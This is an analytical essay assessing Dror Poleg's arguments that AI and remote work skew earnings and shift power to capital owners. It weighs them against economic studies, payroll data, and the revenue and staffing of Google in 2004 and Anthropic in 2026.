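# Dror Poleg on AI, Inequality and Who Captures the Gains

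## Who Dror Poleg is and what he argues

Dror Poleg is an author and speaker in New York who writes about how technology changes work, cities and markets. Since 2020 he has argued that digital technology weakens the link between the hours people work and the value they produce. His first examples came from remote work, and most of the later ones have come from artificial intelligence (AI).

Poleg's argument has five steps. Output becomes less tied to hours worked. A few people then earn far more than everyone else. Owners of companies and other capital gain power over workers, and firms need fewer people to grow. The state should therefore tax the winners heavily and share the proceeds. Poleg wrote about these steps in separate essays over about six years, and out of order. He proposed the remedy in January 2023, two years before the essay that states the first step in general terms.

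### Career and publications

Poleg calls himself "an economic historian by training, an entrepreneur and investor by experience" in his newsletter. His website biography lists a master's degree in economic history from the London School of Economics and work as a private equity executive, startup founder and parliamentary adviser. His first book, *Rethinking Real Estate* (2019), is about how technology affects property and the cities around it. The publisher's page carries praise from people at British Land, PwC and Cushman & Wakefield, so the book found an audience in the property industry.

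He now earns his living by writing, speaking and advising. More than 30,000 people read his newsletter, and his AbeBooks author profile lists JPMorgan, UBS and HSBC among the companies he briefs. In early 2023 he began sending paying subscribers chapters of a second book, *After Office*, about a world in which offices no longer determine where people live and how they spend their days. He expected to finish in about five months, but that autumn he was still working through the draft and some 150 shorter pieces, according to his newsletter archive. Pan Macmillan plans to publish his next book, on "the new rules of work, wealth, and power", in 2027.

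Poleg's website biography mentions teaching and talks at the University of Zurich, Wharton, MIT and Columbia, but no academic papers. He writes for managers and investors, which helps explain why his essays on AI contain more advice than measurement. In 2023, several of them also advertised his own AI course.

### From remote work to AI

Around the start of 2021, Poleg wrote in the *New York Times* about how remote work would affect offices. The article, which is available from HR Asia as *The future of offices when workers have a choice*, is cautious and contains a fair amount of market data. He expected demand for offices to fall moderately, and he thought landlords would have to win over individual workers the way makers of consumer products win over customers. He saw employees who could now live anywhere as the main beneficiaries.

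By the end of August 2021, Poleg had turned to the employees who might lose from remote work. In a second *New York Times* article, *The winners of remote work*, he argued that hiring within commuting distance had limited the pay of the most sought-after staff, because only so many employers were nearby, and had protected ordinary staff from distant rivals. Remote hiring removes both the limit and the protection, so workers face "a higher ceiling, but a lower floor as well". He put it more bluntly on Twitter in February 2022, writing that worse players would get into the NBA if its teams hired only locally. Fortune quoted the posts in *Could a remote workforce lead to more income inequality* (2022).

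Four essays on inequality followed within eight days in December 2022. Poleg's podcast, *Rethinking with Dror Poleg*, on which he reads his essays aloud, dates and briefly summarizes each one. The summaries attribute inequality to networks, creative work and remote work. None mentions AI, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks earlier. Poleg therefore had an account of inequality before AI became his subject.

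In a 2023 interview with FlexOS, a publication about the future of work, he described how remote work had made it easier to bring AI into the workplace. People who work apart communicate through chat, shared documents and recorded calls. They work at different hours and are judged on the finished pieces they hand in. A chatbot can fit into that process, though it could hardly join a conversation in a meeting room. Better AI tools then make remote collaboration easier, which moves more work online, where AI can be used.

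In other essays from 2023, Poleg wrote about who profits. *You Have to Own* advised individuals to acquire assets because technology was shifting power towards capital. In *Who Gains From AI?* he used the results of Meta, the owner of Facebook, to argue that giant platforms and very small firms would do well while medium-sized firms struggled. He expected technology companies to gain more from AI coding tools than their programmers would. He continued writing about property in his two *Atlantic* articles. The first, from June 2023, described how empty offices damage cities, banks and pension funds. In a note on the second, *The Problem with Cities*, from 2024, he wrote that a growing economy no longer filled offices as it once had.

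His view of employment has been less steady. In May 2025 he published an essay called "AI Is Too Busy To Take Your Job". Its reasoning, as given in Keen On's interview *AI Is Too Busy to Take Your Job*, is that AI uses so much energy that society will save computing power for critical tasks and leave much of the rest to people. Nine months later, in *Welcome To The Jobless Boom*, he described growth that no longer leads to hiring. Both could be true if firms kept their existing staff and stopped adding more, but the first essay suggested a better outlook for workers.

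| Date | Essay | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *Rise of the 10X Class* | Remote work lifts the limit that geography put on top pay |
| By 31 August 2021 | *The winners of remote work* | A higher ceiling and a lower floor for workers |
| 13 December 2022 | *The Middle Class Is Dead. Long Live the Long Tail Class* | Incomes will not form a bell curve when work is creative and runs through networks |
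| 14 December 2022 | *Why Inequality is Efficient* | The constraints that kept incomes close together are weakening |
| 6 January 2023 | *It's Time for a National Success Fund* | A public fund should invest taxes on innovation |
| 28 April 2023 | *You Have to Own* | Power is moving to capital, so people should own some |
| 1 August 2023 | *Who Gains From AI?* | The middle is the worst place to be |
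| September or October 2023 | *Inequality and Abundance* | Inequality will persist but can be made irrelevant |
| Around December 2024 | *It's Time to Rethink Inequality* | The fight against inequality clings to the twentieth century |
| 20 March 2025 | *The Nonlinear Economy* | Effort and reward have come apart |
| 12 May 2025 | *AI Is Too Busy To Take Your Job* | Energy is too valuable to spend on what humans can do |
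| 18 February 2026 | *Welcome to the jobless boom* | Growth no longer brings hiring |

### The evidence in the essays

*Rise of the 10X Class* shows how Poleg usually builds a case, moving from history to theory to examples. He begins with the economist Alfred Marshall, who observed in 1890 that the best barristers, doctors and singers were earning more than ever while moderate talents fell behind. He then draws on Sherwin Rosen, who explained in 1981 why small differences in talent bring huge differences in pay when one performer can serve a very large market. His examples include the singer Elizabeth Billington, who earned about £10,000 in 1801 (some £750,000 in 2020 money) and could sing only to the people in the room, and Charli D'Amelio, a teenager on TikTok who made $48,000 per post in 2020. From this, Poleg predicts a "10X class" of professionals who fall short of celebrity but earn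 about ten times the usual pay in their field.

The essay has no formal model and no estimates of its own. A model would specify how pay depends on talent and market size, so a reader could work out whether the multiple should be two, ten or fifty. An estimate would use pay records to measure how much of the change in pay came from remote hiring. Without either, it is hard to say how large the effect should be or what finding would count against the argument.

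Poleg's argument therefore depends heavily on his examples, and one of them doesn't support it. In the 2021 article he pointed to Peloton, which sells exercise bikes and streamed classes. A few dozen instructors "who could live anywhere they liked" taught some four million members, and some earned more than $500,000, over twelve times the median for their profession. The technology writer Ed Zitron, in *Remote Work Has Inequality Problems, But That Doesn't Make The Office Superior*, objected that Peloton's instructors have to film in the company's studio. He is right that this undermines the example as evidence that employers can hire from afar, which is what Poleg needed to show. The example still illustrates Rosen's point about reaching customers from afar, since a broadcast class lets one instructor replace many.

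The same article also cites a 2020 study by the economists David Autor, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, who found that most of the rise in income inequality over two decades occurred among people with similar levels of education. That fits Poleg's account of growing inequality between colleagues, though the trend began long before the pandemic sent office workers home. He has recently begun to publish data as well. His *Deep Dives* include ten charts from August 2026 on how software companies' revenue and hiring have diverged since 2022. Such charts can show that a gap has opened, but attributing it to AI would also require ruling out other causes, such as a correction after the pandemic hiring spree.

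### Income, wealth and skewed distributions

Income is what someone receives over a period, such as a year's wages, rent and dividends. Wealth is what they own at a given moment, minus their debts. Wealth yields income, and people with high incomes can save more of that income, which adds to their wealth.

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers; most of the rest goes to owners of capital. If a country's income is 100 and its workers receive 60, the labour share is 60%. If income then grows to 120 and total pay to 63, workers have more money but the labour share falls to 52.5%.

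The labour share doesn't show how pay is divided among workers. When a star engineer's salary rises tenfold, pay becomes more unequal, yet the labour share also rises, other things equal. Poleg's second step (earnings become skewed) and his third (owners gain power) are therefore separate claims that need separate evidence, and they can even move the labour share in opposite directions.

A list of ten people's yearly incomes, in thousands of dollars and sorted from lowest to highest, can show what skew does. The average is the total divided by ten. The median is the middle of the list, halfway between the fifth and sixth incomes.

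| Case | Ten incomes | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered around the middle | 38, 42, 45, 48, 50, 50, 52, 55, 58, 62 | 50 | 50 |
| Skewed, same total | 20, 24, 26, 28, 30, 30, 32, 35, 45, 230 | 50 | 30 |
| Skewed because only the top grew | 38, 42, 45, 48, 50, 50, 52, 55, 58, 312 | 75 | 50 |

The first list is roughly a bell curve, with most people near the middle and few at either end. In the second, the average income is the same, but the typical person earns two-fifths less, and nine of the ten people earn less than the average. The third list is just as lopsided at the top, but nobody on it is poorer than in the first.

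Poleg's essays shift between these last two cases. The "lower floor" of 2021 fits the second, since it means that some workers end up worse off. His later talk of abundance fits the third better, since the problem there is who gets the growth. He also oversimplifies the history when he writes of a past "normal income distribution", because real incomes have always had a longer tail at the top than a bell curve does. He can reasonably claim, however, that the tail is getting longer and reaching into ordinary professions.

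### Why effort and reward come apart

*The Nonlinear Economy*, a short essay, is the closest Poleg comes to a general theory. He starts with the balance sheets of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Fifty years ago, he writes, 90% of the assets on them were tangible things like car parts and raw materials. Today around 90% are intangible things like code, content, brands, relationships and knowledge.

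The figures cannot come directly from balance sheets, because accounting rules exclude most of the software, brands and know-how that a company develops itself. Calculations of this sort usually subtract a company's tangible assets from its stock-market value and count the remainder as intangible. The shift is real, but the 90% figure is less reliable than it looks because it rises with share prices, even in a bubble.

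Poleg then moves from assets to production. In linear production, inputs largely determine output. A soap factory that doubles its ingredients and labour makes about twice as many bars. Nonlinear production is closer to writing songs, where the same effort may produce a worldwide hit or nothing, and nobody knows beforehand which. In the FlexOS interview, he said that ten factory workers make ten times as much as one, but a thousand people trying to sing like Freddie Mercury do not add up to one Freddie Mercury.

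Poleg argues that selling has changed in the same way. In the 1950s, a manufacturer could advertise washing machines on the one or two television channels available and reach 70 or 80% of its customers. Now almost anyone can order a washing machine from a supplier on Alibaba, and the hard part is getting noticed. He argues that even the value of physical products such as Tesla cars and Marriott hotels depends on software and stories.

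Poleg concludes that extreme uncertainty and disproportion now govern "all business". This goes further than his evidence and his own remark, a few lines earlier, that linear production still matters in many fields. The shift to intangible assets at 500 large companies is a poor guide to how most people earn their money. A nurse or a bus driver who works twice the hours still does about twice the work.

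The essay also contains almost nothing about pay. A music company might employ ten songwriters on equal salaries, one of whom writes a hit. Their output would be very unequal but their wages would be equal, because the company's owners would keep the extra income from the hit. If the company paid the writers royalties instead, their earnings would be unequal too. Those earnings would even out somewhat over a career if a different writer had the hit each year, but not if the same writer always did. So nonlinear production can enrich a few workers or only their employers, depending largely on whether the person who writes the hits can take them to an employer who offers more.

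## Why a few workers pull ahead of the rest

Poleg argues in *Rise of the 10X Class* that programmers, designers and lawyers could end up in as strong a position as a songwriter with hits and several offers. He starts with singers, whose earnings changed dramatically once people far away could hear them.

### From the opera house to the record player

Marshall thought the best singers of his day earned more because the public had grown richer and could pay a premium for quality. He doubted that any of them would earn much more than Billington had, as long as the number of people a human voice could reach was limited. Within a few years record players were on sale, and radio, film and television followed. Poleg notes that in 1958 Frank Sinatra earned nearly $4 million, while the head of U.S. Steel earned $300,000.

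Rosen's theory of superstars depends on two conditions. The first is imperfect substitution, meaning that people who want the best won't settle for more of something worse. Poleg makes this point about Freddie Mercury. The second is what Rosen called a joint consumption technology, such as a record or a broadcast, which lets one seller serve many buyers at little extra cost.

Suppose two singers each fill a hall of 500 seats every night, and the slightly better one charges $22 a ticket instead of $20. One takes in $11,000 and the other $10,000. If both then sell recordings at the same price to a million listeners, nearly everyone buys the better one's, and the 10% gap in earnings becomes enormous with no change in talent. The better singer has an advantage only because listeners care who sings. Recordings widen it because they don't run out as seats do, so the other singer no longer gets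 the overflow.

### Geography as a cap on programmers' pay

Poleg believes programmers meet Rosen's first condition. He quotes Alan Eustace, then a vice president of engineering at Google, who valued a top engineer at no less than 300 times the average. With average pay of $100,000, that would justify a salary of $30 million, but Poleg concedes that not even Google's chief technology officer received that much. He blames local hiring, because only nearby employers could bid for Google's engineers even though Google could sell software worldwide.

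Remote work lets more employers bid for the same worker. In *Inequality and Remote Work*, Poleg adds that the best people get more done without commutes and noisy offices, and that a larger market makes people more likely to find a job that suits them unusually well. He also thinks offices restrain pay, writing in a Twitter thread reported in *The death of offices and the rise of remote work* (Berger, 2022) that it is hard to pay one programmer 20 times more than the person at the next desk. Machines then widen the gap by taking over routine tasks, which lets creative people do only what they do best.

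This argument has a gap. Sinatra had millions of buyers at once, whereas a remote programmer has more potential employers but still works for only one or two at a time. Suppose an engineer is worth $300,000 a year to every local company, while one distant company would pay up to $800,000 and another up to $900,000. Remote hiring could raise the engineer's pay to a little over $800,000, since the second company only has to outbid the first. That raise comes from a better match and doesn't keep growing with the number of employers. Rosen's theory applies much more directly to people who sell copies of their work.

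*The Winners of Remote Work* uses online teachers as an example of how widely earnings can vary. One instructor on Udemy, which sells recorded courses, had earned millions. On Outschool, which offers live online classes for children, hundreds of teachers earned more than $100,000 a year and dozens more than $230,000, while most earned far less. Poleg acknowledges that many of the low earners treated teaching as a hobby, so part of that gap reflects hours worked rather than talent or luck.

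### Ten professors and 1,600 students

Poleg's best example comes from Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University's business school. In *Winner Takes Most*, Galloway tells Poleg that the largest classroom limited his course to 160 students, but when teaching moved online, the university asked him to take 280. He reckoned that everybody wanted the same four or five professors at the school, and that the others filled their classes largely because the popular classes were full.

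Suppose ten professors teach 160 students each, and four of them are the favourites. If each favourite can take 280 students, those four teach 1,120 of the 1,600 and the other six share the remaining 480.

| Limit per course | Students per favourite | Students per other professor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 160 | 160 | 1 |
| 280 | 280 | 80 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | No students left for the other six |

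At the middle limit, if every student pays the same fee, the favourites earn 3.5 times as much as their colleagues, although nobody has become a better or worse teacher. At 1,000 students per course, which Galloway also expected, two professors could teach everyone, and even some of the favourites could be left without students. The example assumes a fixed number of students and that professors receive the fees. A university that pays salaries could keep most of the gain.

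Poleg thinks even the workers who pull ahead can't count on staying there. He tells Galloway that perhaps 10 to 15% of the creative class will break away from the rest, but that membership of this group "is going to change constantly". A person might have a hit today and no idea what to do tomorrow. High pay in one year is therefore worth less than it looks, because it has to cover the years after the work stops.

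Rapid turnover at the top is hard to reconcile with another of Poleg's claims, that success goes increasingly to those who already have it because customers and algorithms favour whatever is popular. If so, the same people should stay on top for longer. Both forces may exist, but only rapid turnover would make lifetime incomes more equal than yearly ones. Deciding between them would take records that follow the same workers for many years, which Poleg doesn't provide.

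### Office work across countries

Remote hiring also affects inequality between countries. In *The Winners and Losers of Distributed Work (Part 1)*, Poleg begins with a well-known chart by the economists Christoph Lakner and Branko Milanovic. They ranked the world's population by household income, regardless of country, and plotted how much incomes grew at each rank between 1988 and 2008.

The curve looks like an elephant with a raised trunk. The world's poorest, at the tail, gained modestly. The growing middle classes of Asia, above all China, gained much more and form the high back. The line then falls for the middle classes of rich countries, roughly between the 75th and 85th percentiles, whose incomes stagnated, and rises steeply for the richest 1%. Poleg attributes much of this to factory work moving to cheaper countries, which benefited the people who took the new jobs and the managers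 and shareholders who saved on wages.

Poleg expects office work to follow. Part 2 of *The Winners and Losers of Distributed Work* predicts rapid income growth for remote workers in low-wage countries and little or none for the former office workers they replace in rich countries. Providers of "commodity" services, meaning clearly defined and fairly interchangeable tasks, are most at risk. These tasks include a lot of software development and accounting, and even some medical advice. People without internet access or the right language would miss out. At the very top, he expects more individuals who live off intellectual property and fewer corporate employees.

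If Poleg is right, the world could become more equal while many countries become less so. A bookkeeper in Manila might earn more and one in Manchester less. But his forecast is rough and has no data behind it, and he assumes that people will do the work. Clearly defined tasks are also the easiest to automate. If AI does the bookkeeping, the bookkeeper in Manchester still loses income, with no gain for the one in Manila.

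### How much better are the best programmers?

Poleg writes that "extensive research" supports the idea that some engineers are ten times as productive as others. He traces the idea to a 1968 paper by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, which tested whether programmers worked faster with direct access to a computer than when they had to wait two hours for results. Twelve programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each solved two problems. On one problem, the slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1.

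That ratio compares the best with the worst, so it gives little indication of how far the best are ahead of the average, which is what a tenfold salary would depend on. The superstar market Poleg describes also requires a few people far ahead of the rest, but the outliers Sackman and colleagues observed were a few extremely slow programmers. They suggested that employers could save a lot by weeding them out.

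The 28:1 ratio has not held up well either. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, pointed out that it mixed people who had direct access to the computer with people who didn't. Separating them reduced the ratio to 14 to 1, and leaving out people who used a more laborious programming language reduced it to 9.5 to 1. He then collected work times for 614 people from many experiments. The slowest quarter typically took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter.

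*Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) uses other data and reaches a higher figure, concluding that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. It bases this on a ratio of 3.7 between the 90th percentile and the median. But the data are hours taken to finish a task, so programmers at the 90th percentile are slow, and the ratio again measures how far slower programmers fall behind the median.

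Poleg could fairly reply that workers' ideas and choice of problems matter here, rather than their speed. Timing people doesn't show who will think of Gmail, and experiments that give everyone the same problem leave out the choice of problem. That is a reasonable defence of large differences in value, but the tenfold figure is still supported only by anecdotes and the opinion of a Google executive.

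### What AI does for novices

AI would speed up the process Poleg describes if it helped the best workers most, but the best-known workplace study found that it helped them least. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

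Agents with the AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, while the best became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. Some of the improvement lasted when the system was down, which suggests that agents had learned from it. If a novice resolves two problems an hour and an expert three, a 30% gain lifts the novice to 2.6 and cuts the expert's lead from 50% to about 15%.

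Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured output, though, and had no data on wages or on whom the company hired. The assistant also ran on GPT-3, an early language model that could help an agent but not do the whole job. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a more recent field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that AI improved interactions with customers but did not resolve more of their problems, and that it disrupted the work of top performers. Neither study supports the idea that AI mainly helps stars.

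*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) links working in a job more exposed to AI with higher pay for less educated workers, but the benefit shrank with education and became a loss for people with master's degrees and above. So AI appears to have reduced the reward for education in Beijing. Pay also suffered in occupations where many applicants competed for each position, and Poleg predicts this kind of crowding too.

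Wage comparisons leave out people without jobs, and some novices may no longer be getting hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89/110 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

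Most of the difference comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. The difference is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them. In jobs where AI mostly assists people, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

AI may not be the whole cause. Jobs more exposed to AI employ more graduates, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from about 18 percentage points to 9. The divergence is also smaller in national surveys, and some of it began before ChatGPT.

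These results give some support to Poleg's view that workers at the bottom will do worse. He worries about replaceable workers, and a beginner whose knowledge comes mostly from textbooks is easier to replace than someone with years of practice. The results don't yet support his view that workers at the top will earn more. Base pay has hardly moved. However, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) explains that base pay excludes bonuses and shares, where most of a star engineer's rewards would appear.

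### Expertise and judgment

Whether AI narrows or widens pay gaps may depend on which part of a job it takes over. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, divide each occupation into expert tasks, which need special training, and inexpert ones, which most people could do. When a machine takes over the inexpert tasks, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. When it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls.

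They illustrate this with two kinds of clerk, both of whom lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost filing and simple arithmetic and kept the difficult problems, so their wages rose 39% while their numbers fell 32%. Inventory clerks lost the difficult part, tracking and pricing, and kept the counting and stacking. Their wages fell 13% and their numbers grew 175%. Across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, a rise of one standard deviation in the expertise a job required was associated with an 18% rise in wages.

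Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, draw a different distinction, between prediction, which is working out what is likely to happen, and judgment, which is deciding how much each possible outcome matters. AI makes predictions easy to get. This helps other workers catch up in jobs where the best stood out for predicting well, such as customer support, but makes the best workers even more valuable where they stood out for their judgment. Agrawal and colleagues expect call-centre wages to rise in India relative to the United States, while innovation may concentrate further in America.

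| What AI takes over | Example | Predicted pay gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inexpert tasks in a well-paid job | Routine code written by senior engineers | Wider |
| Expert tasks in a well-paid job | Diagnosis by doctors, if nurses may use AI to do it | Narrower |
| Expert tasks in a low-paid job | Tracking and pricing by inventory clerks | Wider |
| Prediction, where the best stood out for prediction | Customer support | Narrower |
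| Prediction, where the best stood out for judgment | Scientific research | Wider |

Autor and Thompson expect doctors' pay to fall if AI can diagnose and the rules let nurses use it, but Agrawal and colleagues list diagnosis among the jobs that need judgment, where they expect experts to gain. Which outcome is more likely depends largely on whether good doctors stand out for recognizing the disease or for deciding what to risk when the diagnosis is uncertain.

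Both also have trouble with the evidence. Autor and Thompson predict that AI will lower pay for junior programmers but may increase their numbers, because people with less technical skill can enter the field. So far, payroll data on young workers in jobs exposed to AI show fewer jobs and steady base pay instead. They could explain this by saying that AI is removing so many tasks that employers need fewer beginners.

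Agrawal and colleagues took their example of a widening gap from a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT. The paper reported that AI raised the output of the top tenth of scientists by 81% and barely helped the weaker ones. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. The reasoning about judgment may still be right, but the example is not evidence for it.

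### Equal performance, unequal rewards

Poleg has a good reply to the customer-support study. AI can make people equally good at a task without making the market reward them equally. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) develops a version of this argument, using a model in which AI adds the same amount to everyone's output. If two workers produce 2 and 4 units alone, and AI adds 4 to each, they produce 6 and 8. The better worker's lead falls from 100% to 33%.

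Skill then matters less for pay, and more of the value goes to whatever AI can't copy, such as private data, computing power and access to customers. Ownership of these is far more concentrated than skill, so inequality can grow even as workers become more alike. Inequality may instead shrink if good AI is cheap and available to every company. Chen and Meng propose a mechanism without forecasting the outcome, and they explain that existing figures on pay by occupation can't test it.

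The economics of stardom offers a second explanation for the same result. Rosen thought stars were at least somewhat more talented than their rivals. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) describes a long dispute over this point, in which Adler has argued that stars need not be more talented. People enjoy music more when they know it well and can discuss it with others, so they gather around the same performers, and early luck can decide which ones. Poleg's remark that customers choose what others have already chosen is closer to Adler's view than to Rosen's.

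If stars win on quality, AI that improves everyone's work should weaken them by helping their rivals catch up, but it may not affect them if they win on fame. If all ten professors had an AI tool that made their lectures equally good, students might still crowd into the four famous courses, leaving the same 3.5-to-1 gap.

If the reply is right, Poleg's prediction of inequality still holds, but different people benefit. His 10X class consists of people with rare skills, and AI may make many of those skills common. A professional would then need a following, a brand or a stake in the business to stay ahead, and companies already own most of the data and computing power.

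## Owners, workers and firms that need few employees

Poleg's advice to acquire assets dates from April 2023, before there was much evidence on how AI affects pay. His reasons were as much political as economic. He thought owners needed workers less and less, and that workers would lose influence as a result.

### Why owners once needed workers

Poleg's *You Have to Own* begins with a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that technology keeps shifting leverage from labour to capital. Poleg traces this shift to the industrial revolution, when people who owned machines gained power over people who operated them. Workers' rights and the welfare state moderated it in the twentieth century, partly, he argues, because owners still needed millions of people to make their goods and, "perhaps more importantly, to fight in wars". Factories and armies now need fewer people, so he finds it hard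 to see what would stop power from moving further towards owners.

The point about war has some historical support. In their 2016 book *Taxing the Rich*, the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that governments taxed the rich most heavily when they raised mass armies, because conscripts' families could demand that the wealthy sacrifice something too. The point about production is less convincing so far, since companies still employ most working-age adults in rich countries. Poleg also leaves out the vote, which workers keep even if employers stop needing them. If workers' usefulness were their only source of power, his plan to tax the winners would have little chance of passing.

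### Who can afford to lose most bets

Ordinary people used to build wealth through a steady corporate job, some shares and a house. Poleg expects such jobs to become harder to keep. He suggests owning other things, such as intellectual property, a mailing list with an audience or a stake in someone else's project. He observes that rich people now differ from everyone else more in when they buy than in what they buy. They invest before a company has a product or a building exists. He concludes that others must also invest earlier and assume that most of their investments will fail.

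That is much easier with a lot of money. Suppose a $1,000 bet has a one-in-twenty chance of returning $30,000 and otherwise returns nothing. On average it pays back $1,500. The table shows the risk for people who put all their savings into separate bets of this kind.

| Savings | Number of bets | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 | 95% |
| $5,000 | 5 | 77% |
| $20,000 | 20 | 36% |
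| $100,000 | 100 | Under 1% |

All four savers have the same average return of 50%, but the one with $5,000 will probably lose all of it. Poleg tells people to "overestimate the probability of low-probability outcomes", which is bad advice if taken literally. If the true chance were one in fifty, the same bet would return only $600 on average, and someone who still thought it was one in twenty would keep buying.

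A fund could help by letting a hundred people with $1,000 each share a hundred bets. But the best early investments tend to go to people with connections, and American rules limit many private share offerings to people who earn over $200,000 a year or have more than $1 million besides their home. Poleg calls for new ways to save, including more experiments like employee share schemes, and wants governments to encourage them. Building an audience takes more time than money, but it means entering a market where a few people get most of the attention.

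### From San Francisco to the jobless boom

*Welcome To The Jobless Boom* grew out of a pitch that Poleg made to *The Atlantic* two years earlier. Growth normally leads to hiring, hiring fills offices, and offices fund cities. He believed this chain had broken permanently, and his main example was San Francisco. Investors were pouring money into the city's AI companies while over a third of its offices were empty. The vacancy rate reached a record 36.8% in mid-2024, according to Axios' *SF office vacancy rate hits new high but expected to decline* (2024).

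In the *Atlantic* article, published that July, Poleg cited a forecasting model from NAIOP, a trade association for property developers. The model had predicted office demand reliably for decades but was suddenly off by 90%. His draft was blunter, arguing that expecting AI to revive office districts was like expecting automation to revive factory towns.

San Francisco has since become a weaker example. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026, AI was bringing workers and money into the city faster than its housing market could absorb them. OpenAI and Anthropic had each leased about a million square feet of offices in two years. Poleg could answer that this is still very little space for companies with such large revenues, but few factory towns ever recovered like this.

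In the 2026 essay he extends the argument to the whole country. He cites Bloomberg figures showing that the American economy grew 2.7% in 2025 while employment barely grew. For over three decades output and payrolls had moved almost together, and he predicts that they won't converge again, at least "not through the old mechanisms".

Later job figures fit his description. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). Over the previous year they had added an average of 67,000 a month, or about 800,000 a year, which is roughly 0.5% of all payroll jobs. Even that average may prove too high, since the Labor Department had just removed 78,000 jobs from its figures for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

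His explanation is harder to accept because unemployment was only 4.0%. If companies had stopped needing workers, more people should be looking for jobs. Payrolls can also grow slowly when fewer people are available to hire, for instance because many workers retire or immigration falls. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak month to high interest rates and inflation.

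Faster productivity growth doesn't have to stop hiring either. If output grows by 2.7% and employment hardly changes, output per worker also grows by about 2.7%. American productivity grew almost that fast in the late 1990s, yet employers added more than two million jobs a year because demand grew even faster. A jobless boom therefore also requires that demand grow no faster than productivity. Poleg doesn't explain why that should be true now.

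### Google in 2004 and Anthropic in 2026

As evidence, Poleg compares Google with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models. In 2004, he writes, Google needed 2,500 employees to produce $1 billion in annual revenue. In February 2026, Anthropic had the same number of employees and a revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $14 billion.

The Google figure is wrong. Google (2005) reported revenue of $3.19 billion for 2004 and 3,021 full-time employees at year-end. Revenue in the last quarter was $1.03 billion, so Poleg may have mistaken quarterly revenue for annual revenue.

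| Company and period | Yearly revenue | Employees | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google in 2004, according to Poleg | $1 billion | 2,500 | $0.4 million |
| Google in 2004, as reported | $3.2 billion | 3,021 | $1.1 million |
| Google, last quarter of 2004 times four | $4.1 billion | 3,021 | $1.4 million |
| Anthropic in February 2026, according to Poleg | $14 billion | 2,500 | $5.6 million |
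| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 times four | $68 billion | 5,300 | $12.8 million |

The correction shrinks the fourteenfold gap to about fivefold, or fourfold if Google's last quarter is scaled up the same way as Anthropic's revenue. But Anthropic has grown so quickly that the gap has widened again. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue that quarter was $17 billion. It had 5,300 employees by November, and its revenue per employee is now about nine times Google's at the end of 2004. Consumer prices have risen by roughly 70% since then, so the real difference is between five and six times.

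Poleg was right that Anthropic makes far more revenue per employee than Google did, but Anthropic may not always need so few people. Its staff more than doubled in nine months, and Google's parent company eventually employed over 180,000 people. Both companies are also unusually successful, so comparing them doesn't show what is happening at a typical one.

### Where the revenue goes

High revenue per employee doesn't mean that a company's owners keep the money. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (Lü, 2026), a Chinese business report on the company's share prospectus. This money goes to suppliers such as chipmakers and data-centre operators, whose employees aren't counted among Anthropic's staff. Similarly, Google paid 37% of its revenue in the last quarter of 2004 to partners, mostly websites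 that carried its advertisements.

Google still made an operating profit of $640 million that year. Nolan reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The company blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought on short-term contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge caused by the rising value of its convertible notes, which are debt that can be converted into shares.

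Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Lü notes that about $70 billion of this is due within a year. That is slightly more than the company's current annual revenue. Shareholders could do extremely well if sales keep growing, but if sales stall, they will bear the loss, and suppliers will already have received much of the money.

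Anthropic's staff are doing well too. Each employee costs the company over $100,000 a month (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). With 5,300 employees, that is about $1.6 billion a quarter, or 9% of revenue. When the company went public at a value of $1.5 trillion, employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*). At least 400 early employees had $100 million or more.

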